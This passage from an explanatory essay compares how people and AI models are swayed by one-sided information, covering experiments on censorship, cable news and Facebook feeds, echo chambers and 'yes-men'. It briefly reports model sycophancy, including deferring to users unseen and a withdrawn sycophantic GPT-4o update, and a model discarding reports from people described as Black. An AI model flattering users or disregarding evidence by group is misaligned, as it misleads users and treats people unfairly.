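Half of the one-sided readers then received the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these readers would stick to their first recommendation. Instead, about a third changed it, enough to bring support for merging from 88% in one group and 23% in the other back to about the control group's 55%. These readers' confidence fell slightly, from 71 to 67.

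This result is encouraging, but it concerns an invented school that nobody had an opinion about beforehand. The researchers also gave people the missing arguments, whereas in ordinary life people have to find them and want to read them.

### Uncensored internet in China

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when the information is merely available. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing internet censorship, while a control group kept the usual restricted access. The draft, Chen and Yang (2018), describes 1,800 students and 18 months of access. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published paper by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, gives the number of students as 1,400.

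Access to the tools had very little effect by itself. According to the draft, nearly half of the students never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students also received modest rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to uncensored news paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

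Because of what they read, these students knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth and became more sceptical of the Chinese government. The effect was broad but modest. When Chen and Yang combined all the outcomes into one ranking, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

A small reward was enough to change behaviour for good, so fear does not seem to be the main reason the other students stayed away. Chen and Yang think students underestimated the value of what they were missing, and they found that trust in foreign outlets rose with exposure. In an article by the American Economic Association, Yang says that people who want to weaken censorship have to think about demand for information as well as its supply.

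### Fox News viewers and Facebook feeds

Broockman and Kalla, in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), also paid people to watch news from the other political side. In September 2020 they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and offered some of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal rival CNN. These viewers learned about subjects that CNN covered and Fox largely left out, especially the pandemic, and some of their political opinions shifted. They also became less likely to believe that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something bad. Most of these effects had faded two months later, after the payments had stopped and the viewers had gone back to Fox.

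A much larger experiment that autumn found no such change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American Facebook users who had agreed to take part. For three months, through the presidential election, Facebook's software ranked all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for half of them.

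| Source of the content seen | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures, including hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They found no measurable effect on any, and the study was large enough to rule out differences of more than 0.12 standard deviations.

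One explanation is how much each experiment changed what people saw. On a typical day, people with the altered feed saw 92 like-minded items instead of 143. For the median American user, about 7% of what appears on Facebook is political. If that share applied to the 51 missing items, the experiment removed three or four political posts out of more than 250 a day, and the users still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. The people who watched CNN saw hours of political news each week in place of something they would probably have watched on Fox.

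Nyhan and colleagues also point out that persuasion is difficult during a bitter election, and that reducing like-minded content may not undo the effects of increasing it. Many participants had used Facebook for years. They also clicked on like-minded posts at a higher rate when they saw them, which partly offset the reduction.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that like-minded Facebook feeds were keeping Americans divided in 2020 and that changing the ranking would have brought them closer together, but it does not show that one-sided information is harmless. Extreme exposure was also less common than "filter bubble" suggests, since only 20.6% of American users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

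We also cannot assume that the result applies to AI systems. People see a Facebook post about the sweetener while scrolling, whereas they get an assistant's answer after asking about the sweetener and may read nothing else on the subject. The searches that Leung and Urminsky assigned are a closer comparison, and those did change opinions.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and yes-men

Nyhan and colleagues use "echo chamber" for a feed full of like-minded sources. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two conditions that this usage combines. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear other views, perhaps because nobody they know holds them, while people in an echo chamber hear other views but have learned to distrust whoever expresses them.

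Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Hearing the missing arguments can help people in a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or even make matters worse. If a campaigner has warned his followers that scientists paid by the industry will call the sweetener safe, they will take a scientist's statement that it is safe as confirmation of the warning. Nguyen thinks such people need a reason to trust outsiders again before the outsiders' evidence can help.

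By this standard, the readers in the school experiment were in a bubble rather than a sealed echo chamber, because the missing arguments swayed them. The Fox viewers were not in a sealed echo chamber either, because many learned from a channel they might have been expected to reject. The Facebook result fits a bubble, an echo chamber, or the simpler explanation that too little changed.

People in charge can also restrict their own information without meaning to. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) analyses a manager who can judge a subordinate's report only by comparing it with her own impression. Suppose she thinks a new sweetener will sell 100 tonnes a year, and an analyst's research suggests 60. If her impression and his research are equally reliable, the best estimate is 80. But if the analyst knows her figure and his bonus depends on matching it, he does best to report 100,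 and she learns nothing from him.

This happens only if the analyst knows her opinion. If he doesn't, his best guess at her figure is his own best estimate of the truth, so he does best by reporting that estimate honestly. A smaller bonus would also make him more honest, but it would give him less reason to do the research. In Prendergast's account, a firm that can't check the work another way has to give up some honesty or some effort.

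Preference training has a similar structure. The user often states her view in her message and may rate the answer by how well it fits that view. Hiding her view from the model, for example by using software to rewrite her assertion as a neutral question, is like hiding the manager's figure from the analyst.

AI models and human yes-men seem to differ in motive. A human yes-man should speak more freely if he knows his manager will never see the report. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, models still deferred about as much when told that the user would not see the answer.

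### People and models on the same material

Very few experiments have given people and language models the same one-sided material. Cheng, Lee and colleagues came closest, finding that models sided with Reddit posters far more often than human readers did, though the choice of posts may have exaggerated the gap. Glickman and Sharot also found that an AI system picked up more bias than people did from the same judgements of faces, but they tested an image-recognition network, not a language model.

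In a small comparison in the Old Bailey study by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled how strongly each piece of evidence pointed to guilt and which pieces depended on each other. The researchers report high agreement between its labels and crowd-workers' judgements. People and models may therefore assess single items similarly but still differ in how they handle a selection of items. The study can't show whether they differ in this way, because only the models gave verdicts after seeing the evidence in favourable or unfavourable order.

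The same paper uses a formula from economics that can describe both people and models:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. A β below 1 describes someone who changes her mind too little. If β is 0.5, a fair sample of five sweetener studies that should move her to odds of 8 to 1 moves her only to about 2.8 to 1. Large models could follow such rules when the prompt stated them, but small models struggled. Training small models on such rules reduced their errors by 26.5% in settings outside their training.

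A model's ability to act out a chosen bias is useful for simulating people, but it is little evidence of the model's own bias. The formula is also badly suited to selection neglect. The trade association's five studies have a true likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who mistakes it for 8 would need a β of zero to reach the right answer. With that β, she would also ignore fair evidence. The number task Enke used would measure neglect more directly, and people have already been tested on it.

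The effects of reminders are harder to compare because the tasks were different. Asking people to think about what they could not see removed about half of the neglect in the number task and more than half of the gap in the courtroom task. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a warning and an instruction to weigh both sides removed about a third of the shift from added supporting documents and about a tenth of the shift from added opposing ones. But the model had instructions to answer only from its documents, while the students were free to imagine the missing arguments. A fairer test would let the model use what it had learned in training.

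### Six points of comparison

The table shows where people and AI systems seem alike or different. "Separate measurements" means researchers tested both, but on different tasks, so the direction of a difference is more reliable than its size. An analogy is based on evidence about only one of the two, or on how AI systems work.

| Point | People | AI systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Often fail to use it to fill in the missing side | Often drop it when a document contradicts it | Separate measurements |
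| Seeking other evidence | Can, but often don't | Can if given search tools | Analogy |
| Motive to protect a view | Often present, but not needed for the bias | No clear equivalent | Analogy |
| Memory of where a claim came from | Not measured in these experiments | Clear in a labelled document, often lost in stored notes | Analogy |
| Persistence | Varies, and nobody can reset a person | Ends when the context is cleared, unless stored or trained in | Separate measurements |
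| Shared errors | Differ from person to person | Repeated for every user of a model | Analogy |

Prior knowledge does little to protect people or models from being misled. The students in the courtroom experiment could have predicted most of the missing arguments from the background. GPT-4.1 could answer most of the health questions correctly without any documents, but it gave wrong answers after reading one false document. GPT-4.1's failure looks worse than the students', but the lawyers' arguments contained no falsehoods.

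Most Chinese students who could read foreign news for free chose not to. An AI assistant with a search tool isn't limited by boredom, and a second search takes little extra time or computation. But its searches still depend on what its operator allows, and it may repeat the slant of the user's question in every query. Most experiments on models supplied the documents, so they don't show how often a model would look for the other side on its own.

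The laboratory results show that people can be misled without a motive, though they also defend opinions that matter to them. The courtroom students had no stake in the verdict, and Enke paid participants for accurate answers. A model has no reputation or friendships to lose by changing its answer. Its training can still lead it to behave as if it were defending an opinion, which is a reason to examine the rewards used in training.

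AI systems can lose track of where a claim came from. A model can report who wrote a labelled document while the document is in its context, but it usually can't tell which training text a belief came from. Memory software can lose context from even a recent conversation, as when Mem0 kept a user's misconception and dropped the assistant's objection. People also forget who told them things, but the experiments here tested their judgements soon after reading, so they don't show how people compare with AI systems on this point.

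The clearest difference between people and AI systems is how long the effects of selected information last. Clearing a model's context returns it to the answer it would have given before, but nobody can reset a person this way. The Beijing students kept reading foreign news after their rewards stopped, while the effects of CNN on Fox viewers mostly wore off once they returned to their usual channel. What a model learned in training is more like what a person learns from a lifetime of reading, and stored memory falls somewhere between context and training.

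People's errors also vary more. In the number task, some participants ignored the hidden numbers and others allowed for them perfectly, so a group discussing the answer might well include someone who had it right. Two shoppers who consult the same model may get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A model from another developer may give a better second opinion, since models weigh sources quite differently.

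One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can correct them for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Corrections spread much more slowly among people. In Beijing, when a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

### Is a model in a bubble or an echo chamber?

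Nguyen's distinction suggests testing a model by supplying the missing evidence and seeing whether its answer changes. Most models change their answers, as someone in a bubble would. GPT-4.1 recovered some of its accuracy on health questions when Amirshahi and colleagues added a correct document to a false one, and the stance quota tested by Yang and colleagues moved answers back towards neutral.

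However, a model that changes its answer so easily can be misled again just as easily. Gehlbach's readers moved to roughly the view that the full set of arguments would have given them, and presumably remembered why. An assistant that has seen the other eight sweetener studies will give a better answer today, but if tomorrow's search returns only the same two worrying studies, it will be misled again because it won't remember the other eight.

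Some systems do show signs of an echo chamber. An operator told Grok to ignore certain critics of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, so finding more of their articles would not have helped. GPT-5.6 Luna discarded many reports from people described as Black, though nobody had asked it to, so it could receive good evidence and not use it.

Training a model against sycophancy by rewarding it for standing firm may also make it harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 resisted a more credible source almost as much as it resisted users.

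A direct test for an echo chamber would give an assistant one of two versions of five favourable articles about the sweetener. Only the second version would include an unsupported warning that critics of the sweetener work for the sugar industry. The tester would then add the critics' missing studies, which are sound, and compare how far the answer moved in each version. If the warning made the assistant give the studies much less weight, correcting the answer would require independent information about who the critics were, as well as a better search.
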